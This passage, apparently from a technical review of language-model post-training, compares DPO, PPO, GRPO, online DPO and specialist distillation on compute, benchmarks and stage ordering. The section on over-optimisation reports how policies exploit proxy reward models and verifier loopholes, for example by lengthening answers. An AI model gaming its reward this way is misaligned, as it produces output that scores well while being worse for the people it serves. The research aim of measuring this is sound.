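DPO takes a few times as much compute as SFT. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates 11.0 hours for three epochs of SFT on a single H100 GPU and 32.6 hours for DPO, a ratio of about 3.0. A rough calculation gives a similar ratio of 2.7. If running a model over an answer takes one unit of compute and computing the gradients takes two more, SFT takes three units per prompt. DPO takes eight, with six for running and updating the policy on two answers and two for running the reference model on them. The team ran GRPO on four GPUs instead of one.

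Reinforcement learning takes much more compute than DPO because the model has to generate answers during training. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, Ettinger and colleagues used 8 nodes of H100 GPUs for training and 20 for generation. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they used 2 for training and 7 for generation. They estimate that generation took about 5 times as much compute as training for the larger model and about 14 times as much for the smaller one.

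These ratios are higher than the node counts suggest because the training GPUs spent much of their time waiting for rollouts. If they waited 75 per cent of the time, as the team reports, the smaller model's 2 training nodes did the work of half a node, and 7 divided by 0.5 is 14. The same calculation gives 10 for the larger model, so the published figure of 5 fits only if that model's training GPUs were busy about half the time. In one typical run, a step took 1,000 seconds, of which computing the update took 125.

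Long answers make this worse. Olmo 3's rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens, with a limit of about 32,000. If a GPU had to finish one batch before starting another, up to 54 per cent of the generation compute would sit idle while the longest answers finished. The team instead started a new answer whenever one finished. They also improved scheduling and updated the weights without interrupting generation. Together, these changes raised throughput from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second and cut a run of the 7-billion-parameter model from about 15 days to 6.

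Even with these improvements, one pass through the reinforcement learning prompts took 7 days on five nodes, or 35 node-days. DPO on 100,000 pairs takes four to six hours on one node for a model of similar size. Reinforcement learning therefore took more than a hundred times as much node time, though the DPO figure doesn't include making the pairs and is for shorter answers.

### Comparisons from 2023 and 2024

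The early comparisons are out of date because they used policies of at most 34 billion parameters that did not reason at length. Researchers still cite them to argue both for and against DPO.

In the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, it outperformed PPO at summarisation with a 6-billion-parameter model, the largest tested. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO at its best sampling temperature. Human judges who compared the two directly chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's win rate against human-written summaries was 36 per cent and PPO's was 26 per cent. The dialogue test had no PPO comparison because the publicly available PPO model did no better than its base model.

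A weak reward model, the cause Shi and colleagues give for PPO's worse results on these tasks, cannot be the whole explanation. In a test on film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO received the true reward instead of a learned one. Poorly chosen settings are a likely cause, since PPO is very sensitive to its settings.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) shows how sensitive PPO is. The team trained a 34-billion-parameter code model with PPO and measured the share of introductory programming problems it solved within five attempts.

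| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| With a larger batch as well | 42.3% |
| With a slowly updated reference model as well | 44.4% |

With the full set of changes, PPO beat DPO in most of the paper's tests, though a developer who stopped at the second row would have concluded that PPO makes a model much worse. On dialogue, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better in 42 per cent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied.

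The largest gap was on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. PPO solved 22.4 per cent, SFT 15.2 per cent and DPO none. Iterative DPO, which makes new pairs from the updated model after each round, solved 3.2 per cent. These results are limited evidence about preference learning, because PPO received its reward from test cases, making this a test of checked rewards, and because the DPO run failed outright, producing a model that wrote meaningless code.

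The safety experiments are more informative about DPO itself. A model trained with DPO on an existing safety dataset gave safe answers only 55.4 per cent of the time. Running SFT on safe answers from that dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8 per cent, because the policy's own answers were then closer to those in the pairs. Iterative DPO on the model's own answers reached 99.9 per cent after four rounds, compared with 99.5 per cent for PPO, but the iterative model was much less helpful than the PPO one.

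Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the most careful early comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on five preference datasets, using the same pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model, and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It was 2.9 points better in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points worse in truthfulness.

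The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's score on school mathematics from 53.0 to 58.0, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a broader mixture of data raised its score on a reward-model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average of the policy trained with it fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6. A benchmark score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a reward model without a trial run.

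### DPO with fresh answers

DPO can also train on answers from the current policy. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested this in steps, from no refreshing at all to refreshing after every update:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from a copy of the policy.
2. Grade them. For mathematics, a program checks each answer. For chat, a reward model scores it.
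3. Make one pair per prompt. For mathematics, take a random correct answer and a random wrong one, and skip the prompt if all the answers are correct or all are wrong. For chat, take the answers with the highest and lowest scores.
4. Update the policy with the DPO loss.
5. After every s updates, copy the new weights to the model that generates the answers.

Setting s to 1 gives online DPO, and larger values give semi-online DPO. Offline DPO never refreshes the copy. Every version used the same graders and prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of the answers' age much better than comparing DPO with PPO does. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks on the right.

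| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | not reported | not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
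| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved 50 to 60 per cent of GRPO's gain on mathematics and 27 to 39 per cent of it on chat. Online DPO matched or exceeded GRPO on three of the four benchmarks and achieved 85 per cent of its gain on the fourth, Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard result depends on the judge, because online DPO scored 60.1 and GRPO 55.0 when an older version of GPT-4 judged the answers. Generating fresh answers during training seems to close nearly all of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO, and the choice between the two losses seems to matter little here.

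Refreshing every 100 updates was enough for mathematics. This conflicts with iterative DPO's poor results on code in 2024, so those probably came from the data or settings rather than a limit of the method. The evidence is narrow, since Lanchantin and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model, which was not trained to reason at length.

Training DPO on fresh answers removes its main saving in compute, because the policy has to generate during training, as in GRPO. DPO still needs less memory, because each update trains on two answers per prompt instead of a whole group. With semi-online DPO, many GPUs can also generate all the answers for the next s updates in parallel, without waiting for new weights. When the team used more of the answers by pairing every correct one with every wrong one, the results hardly changed.

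Online DPO can also be unstable. Training sometimes diverged suddenly, and increasing Adam's epsilon, a small constant that limits updates when gradients are tiny, made this less common. On mathematics, answers could become extremely short if the reference model stayed fixed, and updating it along with the copy that generates answers reduced that risk.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent head-to-head results are mostly small side experiments in papers about something else, and no method wins them all.

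| Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* | Calling software tools in several languages | GRPO 66.9, PPO 58.4 |
| *AgentArk* | Learning from the discussions of several agents | PPO ahead in 6 of 8 tests, never by more than 0.7 points |
| *Self-Guided Plan Extraction* | Writing plans for another agent | DPO 0.21, GRPO 0.18 |

*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) attributes GRPO's lead over PPO to the way GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, whereas PPO in that set-up normalised advantages over the whole batch. *AgentArk* (2026), by contrast, argues that PPO's value function should give less noisy updates when the reward model is imperfect. The differences it reports are too small to support that, and it recommends GRPO for large runs because GRPO takes less compute. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks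 with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DPO left 166 instructions unsolved and GRPO left 175. The paper suggests that choosing between plans is naturally a pairwise problem, but a gap of nine instructions is weak evidence for that.

Olmo 3 offers a larger comparison of DPO with checked rewards. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model, Ettinger and colleagues got an average score of 72.7 with DPO on delta-learning pairs and 71.9 with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning (RL). The gaps were wider on individual skills. RL led by 82.8 to 75.9 on explicit constraints, which the RL verifier tested directly, while DPO led by 75.1 to 70.7 on a coding benchmark. Because the DPO pairs contained answers from a stronger model, these results compare complete training recipes rather than the losses alone.

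### Sensitivity to stale data

GRPO and PPO assume that rollouts come from a policy very close to the current one. Large runs relax this assumption to keep their GPUs busy. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes the simplest case. While the training GPUs compute an update, the generating GPUs write the next batch with the old weights, so every batch is one update out of date. In Olmo 3's runs, new weights could arrive in the middle of an answer, so a single rollout could contain tokens from several versions of the policy.

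The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on one-step-old rollouts with two safeguards. The mixture-of-experts model sends each token through the same sub-networks in training as in generation, and truncated importance sampling corrects the remaining differences in probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists stability and keeping a useful learning signal as the main difficulties of such systems. Clipping improves stability but weakens the learning signal somewhat.

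The DPO loss needs no such correction, since it is valid for answers from any source. But with old answers, the policy learns distinctions between answers it no longer gives. How quickly this happens depends on the data. Lanchantin and colleagues could wait 100 updates on mathematics, but the same interval made chat training unstable. Their chat dataset had only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates meant about three passes over it.

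### Why a reward model can help without adding information

The benefit of RLHF is puzzling in theory. A reward model fitted to preference pairs adds no human judgements to those in the pairs, and neither do answers sampled from the policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and optimisation is perfect.

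They then tested where this fails, using Pythia models that summarised forum posts. The offline and online versions both used the DPO loss, with the same settings and number of updates. The offline version trained on the human preference pairs. For the online version, they trained a reward model on those pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used only part of the data.

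Extra data does not explain this well, since nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online version brought almost no improvement. Swamy and colleagues instead propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple rule takes fewer examples to learn, so the reward model gets closer to what people want than a policy trained on the same pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward, instead of all possible policies.

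Two further experiments supported this explanation by removing the difference in difficulty. In the first, summaries were only two words long, which made writing them hardly harder than judging them, and the online version gained only about one point. In the second, the reward measured word overlap with a hidden reference summary, so judging required knowing the reference, and the online version gained nothing. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

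A small dataset can cover two-word summaries much better than long ones, so coverage could also explain a smaller gap there. One of the team's tests also suggests that fresh answers matter. When all the pairs came from the SFT model, using a reward model to relabel that model's answers did no better than offline DPO. The improvement came from a further round on answers sampled from the DPO-trained policy. A reward model may therefore be most useful because it can grade answers that no person has seen.

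### When the policy or the reward model is too limited

Shi and colleagues separate the effect of limited networks from that of limited data. With unlimited data, whether DPO or reward-model RLHF does better depends on whether the policy or the reward model is too small.

**When the policy is too limited**, RLHF with an accurate reward model does at least as well as DPO, because it avoids the kind of mistake DPO makes in the three-answer example from Gopalan and colleagues. Fresh answers do not always help DPO in this case. Shi and colleagues construct an example in which online DPO ends up no better than offline DPO.

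**The reward model is too limited.** Suppose people prefer correct explanations, but a small reward model can only measure fluency. RLHF will then train even a very capable policy to be fluent rather than correct. DPO fits the preferences with the policy itself instead of a separate reward model, so it does at least as well as RLHF.

When the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO reach equally good policies. Online DPO can do better than either because it uses its limited capacity to rank the answers the policy currently gives.

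Small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model agreed with these predictions. RLHF beat online DPO when the researchers froze the first half of the policy's layers, but DPO won when they trained only the last part of the reward model. All the experiments used another reward model in place of human preferences, so they confirm the theory's logic more than its relevance to large models.

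**The data is limited.** RLHF can need fewer preference pairs than DPO when the true reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on only a few of many possible features. The reward model scores a finished answer, so it only has to learn those features. A policy trained with DPO chooses tokens one at a time, so it must also learn what is likely to follow each token.

Suppose an answer has two tokens and its reward is 2 if the second token is good and 0 otherwise. After first token A, the reference model chooses a good second token half the time, and after B, a tenth of the time. A reward model can ignore the first token entirely. With beta at 1, however, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by

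$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5\,e^{2}}{0.9 + 0.1\,e^{2}} \approx 2.6$$

DPO has to learn this factor, although the first token has no effect on the reward. With thousands of possible tokens, a simple reward can turn into a complicated set of token probabilities.

Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for two-token answers. If k of d features matter and there are n preference pairs, the reward model's squared error can fall to about (k log d)/n, while DPO's is at least about d/n once n is large. They cite an estimate that 4.2 to 7.5 per cent of features matter in practice. With 4,096 features, the reward model's error would then be 35 to 62 per cent of DPO's, ignoring constant factors, which is a useful but not dramatic improvement. The proof also assumes that the reward model is fitted by searching for the best small set of features, which usually takes too much computation. The guarantee for a faster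 method is too weak to prove an advantage at the sample sizes where the lower bound on DPO's error applies.

The practical evidence agrees with the theory. When Shi and colleagues reduced the training data from 9,000 pairs to 1,000, an ordinary reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did.

### Over-optimisation and other ways to game the training signal

A learned reward is only a proxy for quality, so pursuing it too far makes answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without the cost of human labels. A fixed "gold" reward model played the part of people and labelled the data for a second, proxy reward model. They then optimised a policy against the proxy and tracked its gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

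$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where a and b are constants that change smoothly with the size of the reward model. The score rises until log d reaches a/b − 1, then falls, and returns to its starting value when log d reaches a/b. At that point the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times what it was at the peak. A run that goes well past the peak can therefore lose everything it gained, even while the proxy score keeps rising.

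DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summarisation, using DPO, IPO and a third loss at seven values of beta. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When beta was small, most runs peaked after a quarter of an epoch. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, and IPO was the least affected of the three losses.

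The formula above also fitted these win rates, but a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the fit is weaker support for the formula than it may seem. More usefully for someone running DPO, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted which model of a given size would write better summaries. Adding a length penalty did not prevent the decline, so length is not the only feature that DPO exaggerates.

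Reinforcement learning finds poor answers that a reward model or a checking program scores too highly. Offline DPO does not search for such answers, but it can exaggerate any difference between the chosen and rejected answers in its training data.

Training on one kind of reward can also damage skills that the reward does not measure. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on chat prompts alone, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent, and answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. Training on both chat and mathematics prompts, with the reward model for chat and a verifier for mathematics, raised Math500 accuracy to 57.3 per cent. The AlpacaEval score was 65.6, slightly higher than with chat prompts alone.

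### Decision table

| Situation | Start with | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Stored preference pairs and little compute | Offline DPO for at most one epoch | Quality of samples from early checkpoints, starting at a quarter of an epoch |
| Stored pairs from models very unlike the policy | SFT on good chosen answers, or new pairs from the policy, before DPO | Probability moving to answers outside the pairs |
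| Preferences, a good reward model and enough compute to generate | Semi-online DPO, or GRPO with the reward model | Answer length, and quality as judged by something other than the reward model |
| A reliable program check and prompts the model sometimes solves | GRPO with the verifier | Loopholes in the check |
| A reliable check, but generation and training cannot run at the same time | Semi-online DPO on correct and wrong answers, refreshed every 10 to 100 updates | Sudden divergence and very short answers |
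| A small policy and an accurate reward model | Reward-model RLHF | KL divergence from the reference model |
| A large policy and a small or unreliable reward model | DPO on the original judgements | Small gaps in quality between chosen and rejected answers |
| Few preference pairs about a quality that is easy to judge | A reward model, then training on fresh answers | The reward model's accuracy on the policy's newest answers |
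| Some tasks that a program can check and some that need judgement | One run with a verifier for the former and a reward model for the latter | Scores on each kind of task separately |

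## In what order to run the stages

Almost every published recipe starts with SFT, because reinforcement learning can't reward the model's answers until they are in a form the verifier can read. Developers disagree about what comes next. Meta ran DPO after reinforcement learning for Llama 4, while the Allen Institute for AI ran DPO first for Olmo 3. Several large models from 2026 have no DPO stage in their main pipeline, which instead merges separately trained specialist models.

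### Two recipes from 2024

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how recipes grew from InstructGPT's three steps. Meta post-trained Llama 3 (July 2024) in six rounds without reinforcement learning, starting each round from the best models of the previous one. In each round, the team trained a reward model, sampled several answers to every prompt, kept the highest-scoring ones, ran SFT on them and finished with DPO. Tulu 3 (November 2024) ran SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with a verifier once each, in that order.

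### Llama 4: DPO last

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a new order for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. The team ran light SFT, then reinforcement learning on fresh rollouts, then light DPO. Meta says SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model", which restricts exploration during reinforcement learning and lowers accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta doesn't explain the mechanism, but one possibility is that earlier training makes the model's answers to a prompt nearly identical, which leaves a method like GRPO with no signal.

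To keep SFT light, the team had Llama models judge the difficulty of the training examples and removed those rated easy, which made up more than half of the data. For Behemoth, a teacher model with nearly two trillion parameters, the team removed 95 per cent of the SFT data. During reinforcement learning, the team alternated between training the model and using it to filter prompts, keeping only those of medium to high difficulty. The final DPO stage dealt with what the post calls corner cases of response quality.

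For Behemoth, the post describes SFT followed by large-scale reinforcement learning and does not mention DPO. The team found hard prompts by measuring pass@k with the policy, increased prompt difficulty over the run, and dropped prompts with zero advantage. It also varied the system instructions so that the model would keep following them while it learned to reason.

In its post, Meta reports a "step change in performance" with a recipe that combined a smaller SFT dataset, harder prompts and a new order of stages. It published no ablations, which are runs that change one part of a recipe at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these changes mattered.

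Other experiments support the part of the argument about SFT. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) modifies SFT to keep the model's answers more varied. With Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning from this starting point improved slowly at first and then overtook runs that started from ordinary SFT. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), accuracy after SFT had no significant correlation with accuracy after GRPO, yet every kind of SFT gave a better final result than GRPO alone. Even eight corrupted examples that taught only the format helped. Neither paper tested whether DPO restricts exploration.

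### Olmo 3: DPO before reinforcement learning

Olmo 3 uses the same order of stages as Tulu 3, and Ettinger and colleagues published scores for every stage. Reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Think model ran for 750 steps before the first release. The team later continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Final 3.0 (750 steps) | Extended 3.1 (2,300 steps) |
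|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (explicit constraints) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (less familiar constraints) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

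DPO raised scores by 9.5 points on chat, 6.1 on programming and 4.5 on AIME, but lowered the IFEval score by 3.3. The IFEval loss may be smaller, because another table in the paper lists scores of 83.7 before DPO and 82.3 after.

The first 750 steps of reinforcement learning raised IFEval by 8.4 points, more than reversing the earlier loss on constraints. They added less than two points each on AIME and programming, and lowered chat by 4.4 points and factual recall by 5.1. Extending the run brought much larger gains in mathematics (5.6 points) and on IFBench (20.5 points). But chat fell by another 5.1 points, to exactly its score after SFT. The total fall of 9.5 points is far larger than the noise between repeated evaluations.

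The extension also took a lot of compute. At 1,000 seconds per step, which the team calls typical, 1,550 extra steps take about 18 days on the 28 nodes used for this model. Scores were still rising when the team ran out of compute.

The chat score fell even though about a fifth of the reinforcement learning prompts were chat prompts graded by a judge model. But the 7-billion-parameter Think model gained slightly on AlpacaEval during reinforcement learning, from 50.6 to 52.1. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model rose from 42.2 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO, then fell to 59.8 after reinforcement learning, keeping nearly two thirds of the gain from DPO. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 8.2 to 23.3 to 57.9 over the same stages. Reinforcement learning raised the AIME score far more for this model, which is trained to answer without writing out its reasoning first, than for the Think model.

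Verma recommends the same order. SFT comes first because it takes little compute and gets the model to produce valid attempts. DPO comes second because tone and safety need to be in place before reinforcement learning optimises strongly for task reward, or both will get worse as reward rises. Reinforcement learning comes last because it takes the most compute and is the most fragile stage. The 32B Think scores give mixed support to the reason for putting DPO second. Running DPO first did not protect chat quality, but safety improved during reinforcement learning, even though none of the four prompt categories was about safety.

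Ettinger and colleagues also started the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint instead of the base model. In a test with an intermediate 7-billion-parameter version, this raised the average score over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8.

### Does DPO make reinforcement learning work better?

Scores by stage cannot show whether reinforcement learning should start from the SFT or the DPO checkpoint, because the released models all went through DPO. The team therefore ran reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps from each checkpoint.

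| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

The full sequence finished 2.2 points ahead of the one without DPO. DPO had added 2.6 points to the SFT model, and most of that gain remained after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning itself added 1.8 points to the SFT model and 1.4 to the DPO model, so the averages don't quite support Ettinger and colleagues' statement that it brings greater improvements after DPO. About a third of the final lead comes from GPQA, the noisiest benchmark in the suite, and each score is from a single evaluation run.

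During reinforcement learning, the DPO model kept its initial lead over the SFT model on some benchmarks more than others. It kept the lead on AlpacaEval, where reinforcement learning did not improve scores. On Omega, a set of mathematics problems that the training data targeted directly, both models reached about the same score. On AIME 2025, where the DPO model was hard to improve further, the SFT model nearly caught up. The SFT model did not overtake the DPO model on any of the three, but longer training might shrink the DPO model's lead on targeted skills.

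Prompt selection does not seem to explain the difference. The team filtered the prompts separately for each starting model, but the SFT model did about equally well with either set.

As Meta's argument predicts, the DPO model's answers were less varied than the SFT model's, but its pass@k on AIME was higher at every k up to 32, so the loss of variety had not cut off its ability to reach correct answers. *Thomson* (2026) reports a similar result for two DPO stages of 382 and 67 steps, run as preparation for reinforcement learning. On prompts that neither stage had seen, reward@k, a version of pass@k for graded rewards, rose at every number of samples in every group of tasks. Reward@k was measured before reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about the final result.

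### Why the two teams reached opposite orders

The most likely explanation is that the two teams used DPO for different purposes. Meta used it to polish responses, while the Olmo 3 team used it to teach the Think model reasoning from pairs whose chosen answers came from a stronger model, Qwen 3 32B. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training that makes new behaviour reachable from training that improves behaviour the model can already reach. It usually puts offline preference training in the second group, but the higher pass@k suggests that Olmo 3's DPO also made some new behaviour reachable. It makes sense to add reachable solutions before reinforcement learning and to polish the wording afterwards.

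The models also had different purposes. Later stages partly undo earlier ones, so the last stage strongly influences what the released model does best. Maverick was Meta's general assistant and chat model, and finishing with DPO favours response quality. Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model, and the ten benchmarks in its stage comparison include no chat test. An order that improved chat but made mathematics slightly worse would have looked worse in that comparison.

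Olmo 3 also used heavy rather than light SFT. Its 32-billion-parameter Think model trained for two epochs on about 2.25 million examples, most of them with long reasoning. The model still improved during 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning, so a large SFT stage need not prevent later gains. Meta may have been right about its own data, more than half of which its judges rated as easy.

Habit may also have influenced these choices. Llama 3 already ended each round with DPO, and Llama 4 put reinforcement learning before it. Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 come from the same institute and use the same order. Neither team has published a test of the other's order, and Olmo 3's comparison has no version with DPO last.

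### An experiment that could separate the explanations

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) has a suitable design for testing the order of stages, though it studies a model's values and not its abilities. It compares SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both DPO and GRPO in each order. The shorter paths are needed to separate the effect of a stage from what the model inherited from the stage before.

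To settle whether Llama 4's or Olmo 3's order is better, the design also needs two sets of preference pairs and both a light and a heavy SFT starting point. One set would pair reasoning from a stronger model with reasoning from a weaker one, and the other would use the policy's own chat answers. The researchers would give both orders the same compute and test reasoning, chat and constraint following throughout each run.

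| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| DPO restricts exploration | Models with DPO first end below those with no DPO on reasoning, whichever pairs they used, and the gap grows with more steps |
| The right order depends on the pairs | Reasoning pairs help more before reinforcement learning, and chat pairs help more after it |
| The last stage dominates | Chat is best with DPO last and constraints are best with reinforcement learning last, for both kinds of pair |
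| Heavy SFT is the real restriction | The light start ends higher after reinforcement learning, with or without DPO in between |

This is affordable at 7 billion parameters. Each SFT starting point needs three reinforcement learning runs, one directly from SFT and one after each of the two kinds of DPO. The versions with DPO last can reuse the direct run. With two starting points and three seeds, that makes 18 runs. If each takes seven days on five nodes, as one pass through Olmo 3's prompts did, the total is 630 node-days, or about 121,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues use in their estimates, this costs about $240,000, compared with $2.75 million for training the 32-billion-parameter Think model from scratch.

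A developer with a smaller budget can keep both the SFT and DPO checkpoints and measure pass@k for each on held-out reinforcement learning prompts. A DPO checkpoint with higher pass@1 but lower pass@k is a concern. In that case, a short reinforcement learning run from each checkpoint is a better way to choose between them than following either team's precedent.

### Specialists merged by distillation

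By 2026, many developers were training one model on mathematics, programming, web search, office work and conversation, and when to run DPO had become a small part of the larger problem of combining these domains. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, describes a "see-saw" in which improving one skill makes others worse. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) points out that training on the domains one after another has the drawback of making the final model depend on their order.

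Xiaomi's answer was multi-teacher on-policy distillation:

1. Run SFT on a general model.
2. Make several copies and train each with reinforcement learning on one domain. Lambert and Timbers count about six of these specialists, which become the teachers.
3. Have the general model, now the student, answer prompts from every domain.
4. Send each answer to the teacher for its domain, which computes the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote.
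5. Raise the probability of tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does, and lower the others.

The advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the student gave a token probability 0.10 and the teacher gives it 0.30, the advantage is 1.1. If the student gave it 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the advantage is −2.3. Training on these advantages lowers, on average, the KL divergence between student and teacher, so the teacher has the role that the reference model has in RLHF. Every token gets its own signal, as in SFT, but the student learns from answers it wrote itself, mistakes included. MiMo-V2-Flash can also add the ordinary GRPO advantage to this one.

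| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

Distillation reduced the see-saw but did not remove it. The report claims that the student preserves the best teacher's performance in every domain, but its own results show that the student gained only about a third of the best teacher's lead on BrowseComp and got worse at creative writing, where it served as its own teacher.

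*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) applies the method on a larger scale. DeepSeek previously trained specialists, used SFT to combine their skills, and finished with one GRPO run on mixed tasks. For V4, it still trained each specialist with SFT and then GRPO, but replaced the mixed run entirely with distillation from more than ten teachers. It also stopped using reward models that output a single number. For tasks that no program can check, the policy itself grades answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers.

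DeepSeek compares the student and teacher over the whole vocabulary at each position, because estimates from sampled tokens are noisy. Suppose the student gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the teacher gives each 0.5. An estimate from one sampled token is 0.59 nine times in ten and −1.61 the rest of the time. The full comparison takes more work but gives the true divergence, 0.37, every time. *Motif 3* (2026) used only the sampled token's probability to combine seven specialists, and left verifier rewards out of the merging stage.

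For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA kept the mixed run, with SFT followed by one reinforcement learning stage across all tasks, and then added two rounds of distillation from more than ten teachers. According to the report, mixing so many kinds of task leaves each with only a few examples per batch, which weakens its training signal. After the first round of distillation, the team trained new teachers from the improved student and distilled again. In areas without a specialist, the teacher was an earlier checkpoint of the student.

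Teachers have to be closely related to the student. In *MOPD* (2026), training was smooth when the teachers came from the same starting model as the student, but became unstable with outside teachers, and one such run collapsed at about step 18. An outside teacher gives many of the student's tokens very low probabilities, which produces large negative advantages. It is also easy to train for too long. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined.

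Simpler merging methods may do nearly as well. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned distillation on stored answers matches the on-policy version, and that averaging the specialists' weights recovers most of the gain. If that holds for large models, the main benefit of these recipes comes from training the specialists separately, and the merging method matters less.

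Distillation can also come before reinforcement learning. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared starting points made by on-policy distillation and by SFT on the same answers. The SFT model was slightly ahead at the start, but the distilled model improved much more during reinforcement learning. More varied answers at the start did not predict a better result, which is another reason not to choose a checkpoint by its entropy alone.

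### Reinforcement learning in sequence

Some developers still train one model in sequence. Lambert and Timbers describe GLM-5 (February 2026) as going from SFT to reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general behaviour, with distillation between stages to preserve earlier skills. General behaviour comes last, as it did in Llama 4, but GLM-5 uses reinforcement learning for it instead of DPO.

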